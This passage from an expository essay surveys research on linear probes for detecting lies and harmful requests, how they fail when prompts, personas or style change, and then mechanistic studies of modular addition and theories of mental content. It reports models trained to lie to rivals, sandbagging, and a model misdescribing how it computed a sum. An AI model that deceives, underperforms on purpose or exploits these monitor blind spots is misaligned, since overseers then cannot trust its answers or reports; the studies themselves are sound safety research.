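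One model, trained by reward to play the game, gave false answers on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The latter probes had about twice as many training examples and may have decoded a copy of the bit stated in the prompt, but the activations still contained the information. The ally-trained probe's low score therefore does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

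Testing on held-out ally trials could not have exposed the problem. In a second experiment, Jayabahu compared two ally-trained probes on the same prompt. One had been trained with that prompt and the other with a different wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Reversing a probe's scores can help when its AUROC on a new kind of input is far below 0.5, but a researcher can only know that a reversal is needed by checking labelled examples of that kind. The LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* took probes trained on role-play and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. All five AUROCs were below 0.5, and reversing the scores raised them to between about 0.73 and 0.84.

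### Fifteen characters who reject the facts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of lie-detection probes on changed inputs. They wrote system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five are from fiction, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five are from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts describe the character but don't tell the model how to answer.

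The team asked three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. For example, the assistant said the 1969 Moon landing was real, but when playing a conspiracy theorist, the model said the government had filmed it on a Hollywood set. The team kept a question only if all three models answered correctly as the assistant and gave the opposite answer in character. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, which may or may not be the right target for a lie detector.

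They then tested eight probes from earlier work and a version of one that they had adapted to chat. The probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the models' original responses. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by telling the prompts apart. The team therefore placed both answers to each question after the character's prompt, which they call *shared-persona prefill*.

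The table below shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with probes identified by their training data. All values are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. The last three columns come from further tests.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
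| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Repaired training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Under the shared prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The second probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), where probes had reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception. In both training sets, the honest and dishonest examples had different instructions. The probe that held up best was trained on true and false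 replies to the same prompt, so it could not have learned to tell them apart by the prompt.

An unnatural combination of prompt and answer can't explain why the "Did you lie?" probe failed, although it matters which of the two answers is out of place. The shared prompt forces on the model a true answer it wouldn't have given in character, and this mismatch could have disrupted the probes. To check, the team placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, where the false answer is the unnatural one, and the probe scored 0.991.

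### Three suspects

When a model is prompted to play a character, the true answer is usually the one the model is less likely to give. It also contradicts the character's beliefs and goes against the instruction to play the part. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test set for each of these potential confounders, in which truth and the confounder always imply opposite labels. A probe that tracks only the confounder should score 0 by the formula, and one that tracks only truth should score 1.

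The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability on every question. Likelihood is a plausible shortcut because, with the original separate prompts, the true answer was more likely in 83 per cent of pairs. In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree. In the compliance test, the instruction is to give a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a false one as "[11]", which follows it. Other items require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the answer.

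Several probes did well on the first two tests, but on compliance all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393. The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 on the responses with separate prompts, so it was not a reliable lie detector. The "Did you lie?" probe and the chat-format statement probe both scored 1.000 on likelihood and less than 0.15 on compliance, so likelihood doesn't explain their failure. The result is partly specific to Llama. On compliance, seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4.

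The three tests explain less about the character results than they appear to. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score on Llama, 0.032, yet it reached 0.901 under the shared persona prompt, where the true answer also goes against an instruction. Obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character may be different properties inside the network. Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern. Its "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Some further confounder, as yet unidentified, must have reversed the probe's ranking.

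The same training data can also produce different rules in different networks. Under the shared persona prompt, the chat-format statement probe scored 0.885 on Llama, 0.668 on Gemma 3 and 0.215 on Gemma 4.

### A repaired training set

The team trained their own probe on the simple statements in the first row of the table, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", and their negations. They added questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. The models assign the obedient reply a probability of more than 99 per cent, so the true reply in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely.

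On Llama, this probe scored 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are weaker evidence, because the team designed the training data with those confounders in mind. The characters are a better test, because the training data contain no role-play. The improvement seems to come from the added questions themselves rather than from the third topic they introduced, chemical symbols, since a version with only the two original topics did equally well.

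The repaired probe still performed worse on some characters than on others. On Llama, its lowest scores under the shared prompt were for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books (0.892) and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation (0.894). On Gemma 3, the wizard's score was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these worlds so thoroughly that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. They also expect that many other confounders could make their probe fail.

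### Requests that sound harmful

Lie detection depends on what a model believes, which is hard to establish. Probes for harmful requests avoid this difficulty because harmfulness is a property of the user's message, but they can also fail when the inputs change. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out requests from the same collections, but the classifiers detected only between 0 and 43 per cent of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. They still classified 79 to 95 per cent of unfamiliar harmless requests correctly, so their main error was classifying harmful requests as harmless.

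The team then investigated what the probes had learned. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original collections, mostly scoring above 95 per cent. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o rephrased the same texts with different sentence patterns, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

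In the formula, c is "harmful" and p is roughly "worded like the harmful requests in the training data". Replacing the content changes whether a request is harmful but leaves most of its wording in place, so c and p now disagree on most inputs. As with the horse probes trained without horses, a rule that largely missed the concept was still highly accurate on the original data. Three of the models did better when asked directly whether requests were harmful, recognising at least 96 per cent of the harmful ones in the two unfamiliar collections.

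These accuracies depend on a cutoff, which may exaggerate the failure. If every score drops on a new collection, harmful requests can fall below the cutoff and still rank above harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead. They used 13 collections and tested each probe on one left out of its training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.81 on one of the collections where Wang and colleagues' classifiers had failed. The two studies also used different training data and probed different layers, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the cutoff.

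David and Fomin raised that score to 0.91 by following the user's message with an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign. Averaged across collections, the gain was at most about 4 points. On two of the three models, an instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", with neither letter explained, improved the ranking about as much. Naming the concept therefore contributed little to the gain, and David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

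### A change of style

A shift can also change the style of the text without changing the concept. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed under eight changes of style. Changing the style of an honest answer doesn't make it less honest, so the probes must have depended on something that held only in the original style.

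Kumar then added examples in several styles to the training data. The new probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from their training data, which shows that adding variety can help with cases beyond those added. This is also good evidence that the activations contained a more stable signal and that the original training data were too narrow for the probe to learn it.

However, variety in one respect doesn't guarantee robustness in another. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. But all the lies followed the same template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template. Adding more subjects wouldn't rule this out if the new lies followed it too.

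### Would broader samples be enough?

Many researchers would reply that these failures only show that the training data were too narrow, and that a broad enough sample would fix them. The repaired probe and Kumar's style-trained probes support this, as does *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, probes trained on one type of truth, such as empirical or logical truth, mostly worked on other types but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one of them. A probe can therefore do poorly on new data even if the network has a general representation that the probe didn't find.

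But that joint probe was trained on examples of every type it was tested on. Its success shows that a single direction fits all the known types. It doesn't show whether that direction would detect a new one, and Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss a new type of deception.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer whether they had just lied, using half of the available types of lie. The AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help. These detectors are fine-tuned models rather than probes, and the labels are uncertain, since a review changed about a quarter of them. Still, the result is evidence that varied training data alone may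 not produce a general lie detector.

The amount of variety needed probably depends on the concept. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise situations that could lead to significant harm, and the probes generalised well to varied real-world data. Checkervarty's probes did better on high-stakes situations than on following instructions. Lying, which takes many forms, may be more like following instructions in this respect.

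As with hearts and kidneys, a larger random sample may still contain few cases on which p and c disagree, and a probe that follows p gets only those few wrong. Researchers therefore have to look for or construct such cases, which they can do only if they already suspect p and know how c applies. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote their forced wrong answers because they thought probes might fail to distinguish truth from obedience. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, likewise chose their cases from a psychological classification of deception, which includes concealment and exaggeration, so they knew which kinds of case to cover before they had any labels. Training probes for particular types improved detection by 20 per cent on average.

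Researchers also have to decide how to label the new cases, and careful teams can disagree. When a model that has been told to say false things says something true, Von Klinski and colleagues label the answer honest because it matches what the model says by default. Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies when they follow an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, because the user expects falsehoods. Both choices rest on defensible ideas of what lying is, but they lead to opposite labels for very similar cases. Pooling the datasets would broaden the sample but wouldn't settle which idea is right.

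Some of the necessary cases may also be unavailable. Jayabahu's remedy required labelled trials in which the model deceived a rival. A company monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying has no such examples from that model. It can only use lies it has asked for or trained into a model, and assume that the probe would respond similarly to real ones.

Another way to investigate a confounder is to measure what the network's output depends on. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) begins with chest X-rays that carry a hospital's own marker. If patients at that hospital often have pneumonia, a model's diagnoses will correlate with the marker even if the model ignores it. The team trained models on artificial images in which a visual property, such as a shape or colour, was negatively correlated with the correct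 answer, then audited them on images in which the correlation was positive. A method based only on correlations between the property and the models' outputs got the direction of the property's effect right 18 per cent of the time. The team's own method, which estimates how the output would change if the activations moved slightly along the direction that represents the property, was right 92 per cent of the time. In an earlier test, where the correlation did not change between training and audit, their method failed on properties that concern position, such as whether an object is on the left or the right.

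## Same answers, different procedures

New inputs can reveal a difference between two rules only if the rules give different answers for some of them. In arithmetic, researchers can study networks that agree on every input, because some sets of sums are small enough to check in full. For example, addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums.

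### Storing sums or computing them

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of these sums, or about 3,800. A network can get all of these training sums right by storing each answer or by computing it. The roughly 8,900 held-out sums help to show which it does. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, there is no particular reason to expect a network that has only stored the training answers to succeed on the rest, whereas a procedure for addition should work equally well on all pairs.

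At first, the network answered the training sums perfectly but did badly on the held-out sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure from the network's weights and activations. The network places the numbers on several circles, like the hours on a clock face. On the circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next turns through an angle of w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the cosines and sines of their angles, and combines them using identities such as:

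cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1.

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the angle is 112/113 of a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. The network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

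Testing on held-out sums rules out only a network that has stored just the training answers. A network trained on all 12,769 sums could store every answer. It would then give the same answer as Nanda and colleagues' network on every input, and there would be no held-out sums left to test it on.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two networks that compute sums modulo 59 with perfect accuracy but seem to do so differently. Both place the numbers on circles. One network has ordinary attention, which controls how much each token contributes to the computation, while the other gives every token the same weight.

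Zhong and colleagues report that the network with ordinary attention adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues' network does, and they call this procedure the Clock. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

The other network uses a procedure called the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 are on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

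This procedure fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be closer together on another.

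The two networks give the same 3,481 answers, but they compute different scores along the way. Each network scores all 59 candidate answers and chooses the one with the highest score. With the Pizza, the score on each circle has an extra factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other. So the networks match on every input only if "output" means the chosen answer rather than the full list of scores.

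A network's scores are only indirect evidence of its procedure. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula could explain that much even if the network used only the Pizza procedure, because the two formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the waves in the Clock formula explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial scores built from the Pizza formula.

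### One algorithm or two?

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two procedures. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published and examined the total input to each neuron, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both networks these inputs formed the same disc, the shape expected of the Pizza. They found the same similarity between the two kinds of attention in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

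That conclusion may be too strong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* applies one of Zhong and colleagues' measures to a new set of networks. The measure is low when the right answer's score depends on a − b. Its values for the new networks were all between 0.976 and 0.990, compared with Zhong and colleagues' values of 0.85 for their Clock and 0.17 for their Pizza. The results are compatible if networks can share an early step and differ later, because one measure concerns the neurons' inputs and the other the final scores.

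*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, proposes a description that covers both procedures. The description builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one solve a problem modulo a large number by solving it modulo that number's factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17, ..., 87. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36, ..., 88, and only 10 is on both lists.

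A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to work with, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks still do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie near one another on its circle, and only the right answer fits the groups picked out on all the circles. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order, nearest points first, but store the points still to be visited in different data structures.

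The account correctly predicted that the number of frequencies would grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and that networks adding modulo 66, which does have smaller factors, would favour frequencies that fit those factors exactly. But the description is very broad. The proof that neurons respond to such groups applies to any neuron whose activity follows a wave, and McCracken and colleagues themselves attribute the proof's simplicity to how they defined the groups.

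A broader description fits more networks. "Outputs the remainder of a + b" fits every accurate network, including one that has stored all the answers. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm fits both the Clock and the Pizza, but not the network that stored the answers. A description of the individual multiplications would also distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Whether two networks follow the same procedure therefore depends on the level of description, much as whether two expressions share a sense depends on which of Church's standards is used.

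McCracken and colleagues relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical means of carrying out that algorithm. It can be hard to say which level a description belongs to. McCracken and colleagues call their result an algorithm throughout the paper, but in an appendix they place it at the level of the problem.

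### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Philosophers had a similar dispute about grammar. Noam Chomsky held that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they can't state. In 1970, Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit what a speaker says. Behaviour *fits* a rule that describes it correctly, but a rule *guides* behaviour only if it helps cause it. For Quine, guidance was clear when people knew the rule and could state it. If two grammars allow exactly the same sentences and the speaker can state neither, what could make one of them the speaker's own?

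Gareth Evans answered by imagining a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred simple sentences. One speaker has learned all hundred sentences separately, and another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand the same sentences, but if the second speaker forgets what a name means, they lose all ten sentences that contain it, whereas the first speaker can lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine.

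Martin Davies turned this idea into a general condition. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if one internal mechanism is responsible for all the input-output pairs that the rule groups together. The system doesn't have to state the rule or contain a written copy of it. This condition partly answers Kripke's sceptic about quus, who had only a person's answers as evidence, but a common mechanism still doesn't show which answers are mistakes.

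*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's condition to language models. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet it. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no fixed internal state that triggers the same mechanism every time. Budding replies that the representations need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing.

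The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The model usually gave the new answer to rephrased prompts too, and its answers about unrelated subjects mostly stayed the same. If the model had stored each sentence separately, editing one would not have changed its answers to the paraphrases. Budding treats this as preliminary evidence, because some edits failed to change related answers or changed unrelated ones. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored at the edited location.

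*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a similar case involving addition. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This shared circuit is a reason, beyond the model's record of correct answers, to expect the model to answer new questions of this kind correctly, as long as the circuit continues to control the output.

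### Damaging a network to see what fails

Researchers can study how a network produces its answers by removing part of its computation, which they call an *ablation*. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five main frequencies from their network's output, its error rose significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the error by 70 per cent. It is hard to see why thousands of separately stored answers would all depend on the same five frequencies.

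Nanda and colleagues used the same test to track how the procedure changed during training. They removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training sums. This error rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, so the network was coming to depend on the circles. Over the same period, the intact network's error hardly changed on either the training sums or the held-out ones. A change of procedure can therefore be under way without showing up in the error, even on held-out sums.

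Like Evans's two speakers, Zhong and colleagues' two networks gave the same answers when intact but failed differently when damaged. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got every sum wrong at certain distances between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. This is some evidence that the networks do differ, even if the inputs to their neurons have the same shape.

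*Activation replacement*, which Huang and colleagues used on labelled neurons, can test a proposed algorithm more precisely, because we can use the algorithm to predict how each replacement should change the output. For example, XOR is a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to work out "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", and to output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. For the inputs 1 and 1, both statements are true, so the output is 0. Suppose we think that certain neurons carry "both are 1". We run the network on 1 and 1, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones they have for the inputs 0 and 1, where "both are 1" is false. If we are right, the network should now output 1, which is wrong for 1 and 1.

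### Thousands of explanations for one network

Even when a proposed mechanism passes this test perfectly, other mechanisms may pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so without error. They then interpreted the neurons in each part as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 536 interpretations per part, or about 45,500 in all. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and used activation replacement to look for neurons that carried out each step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

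Most of these explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, which also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some of this incompatibility may be harmless, since a network can run the same algorithm in two places. XOR is also an extreme case, because it has only four input combinations on which rival mechanisms could give different outputs. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, they found fewer explanations.

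However, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 parts that reproduced its output. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

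Quine's question about grammars therefore also applies to the mechanisms inside a network. Interventions rule out every mechanism that predicts their results incorrectly, including some that answers alone can't rule out, but several may remain. In these experiments, choosing the simplest still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. That may be enough for correcting an output, but not for determining which of two algorithms the network runs, unless the two are the same algorithm under a coarser description.

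### Reciting a definition

Asking a language model which rule it follows may not give a reliable answer. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it (*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

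The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples.

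Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a correct definition is better evidence of understanding in people than in models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and write haikus to match. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out these misunderstandings. A model may have a misunderstanding that no person would have, and so answer the same questions correctly without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages in the Russian legend.

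The failures don't all show that a model lacks the concept. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter, because it takes skill as well as knowledge. For the psychology examples, experts had to judge whether the writer of an internet forum post showed a particular bias, and such judgements can be debatable. Some errors may be slips, like forgetting to carry a digit. The failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and may be much lower for current ones.

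These objections weaken the claim that the models don't understand the concepts, but not the narrower conclusion that a correct definition is poor evidence of how a model classifies cases. A model trained on thousands of definitions of slant rhyme may reproduce one by a mechanism that plays no part in judging whether two words rhyme. Davies's condition suggests testing this by changing the activations behind the definition. If the model's judgements changed to match, a common mechanism would probably be responsible for both. Mancoridis and colleagues' benchmark records only answers, so it can't show whether the mechanism is shared.

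A model can state a different rule from the one it uses, even when all its answers are correct. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one path estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

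## What makes an internal state about one thing rather than another

Someone who knows every step of a network's computation may still not know what its internal states represent. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active for dogs and also for horses in poor light. The unit might represent "dog", in which case its activation for the horses is an error, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. Tracing the computation would explain why a horse in poor light activates the unit, but that explanation fits both interpretations.

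### Room for error

This is Fodor's disjunction problem, which came up earlier with wolves that a network classifies as dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. If both dogs and blows to the head can put a person in a certain mental state, a theory that explains content by causes needs a reason to say the state is about dogs rather than about "dogs or blows to the head".

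*Covariance II* describes the simplest theory of this kind, which Fodor called the crude causal theory. On this theory, a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes the symbol to occur. If horses in poor light reliably cause the symbol for dogs, the symbol expresses a property that those horses have, so its occurrence is never a mistake.

A purely extensional reading of a neuron has the same consequence. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the inputs that activate a neuron form its concept, so nothing outside the concept can activate it. The usual scores for text labels also favour the broader reading. Suppose a test set contains 100 dogs and 5 horses in poor light, and the unit is active on 95 dogs, all 5 horses and nothing else. The label "dog" has an IoU of 95/105, or 0.90, while "dog or horse in poor light" has an IoU of 100/105, or 0.95. The broader label scores higher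 whether the unit has a broad concept or misapplies a narrow one, just as "pet" scored higher than "dog" for the pets neuron.

Accounts based on information face the same difficulty as those based on causes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing meant carrying information in this sense, a state could never misrepresent anything. A looser notion of information, such as statistical correlation, allows for error but leaves too many candidates for what the state represents. Landau and Keren point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) that a state that correlates with dogs also correlates with everything on the causal path from the dog, such as the pattern of light it reflects.

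Fodor's own answer, from 1987, was that one causal link can depend on another. Horses in poor light cause the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. It is unclear whether this holds in a classifier, because both responses may depend on the same detectors for fur and legs rather than one depending on the other.

### Functions from evolution and training

Ruth Millikan and Dretske tied content to function instead, an approach called *teleosemantics*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning. The dissertation *Teleological Functionalism* applies the same idea to content, which depends on what *should* have caused a state, not on what did. If a state's function is to detect dogs, it is in error when a horse triggers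 it.

In a neural network, training could take the place of natural selection. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce mistakes on labelled pictures, and the unit presumably has its weights because they helped the classifier recognise dogs. If the training data included dim horses labelled "horse", the unit's responses to them made the classifier worse, so detecting them was not part of the unit's function.

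The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content*, is that functions are indeterminate. A standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, nearly all of which are flies where it lives. Natural selection would have favoured this response equally whether it is described as detecting flies or small dark moving things, so the frog's evolution doesn't settle which it detects. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to AI systems, cites a 1990 complaint of this kind by Fodor. Networks have the same problem with confounders. If every dog in the training data is outdoors, training rewards detecting "dog" and "dog outdoors" equally.

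Davidson raised a different objection in 1987. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact molecular duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would talk and act like the original, but neither evolution nor learning would have given its internal states any function. Most teleosemanticists hold that functions come from history, as *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) notes, so they seem committed to saying that Swampman's thoughts are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which this was the most important reason the author's colleagues gave for not adopting the theory.

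A network could have a similar double. Suppose a program that writes random numbers to a file happens to produce the exact weights of a trained classifier. Both networks would give the same answer to every picture, but on a strictly historical theory only the trained one has a unit that represents dogs. Studying the weights and activations could not tell them apart. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* describes philosophers' hope of determining what a physical system is about from natural facts. If the historical theory is correct, those facts include the system's history, and the developers of many networks have not published the training data.

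Nicholas Shea's 2018 revision makes the historical requirement easier to meet. Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content, but thinks it would acquire some as it learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can then come from learning or design as well as from evolution. It is harder to say which learning counts for a language model. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding notes that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt also counts. She adds that people abandon less successful models, which is also a form of selection.

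### Similar structure, uncertain content

Landau and Keren use this debate to assess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Two networks are "aligned" if pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grows as models get larger and better, even between text models and image models. They suggest that the models are all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

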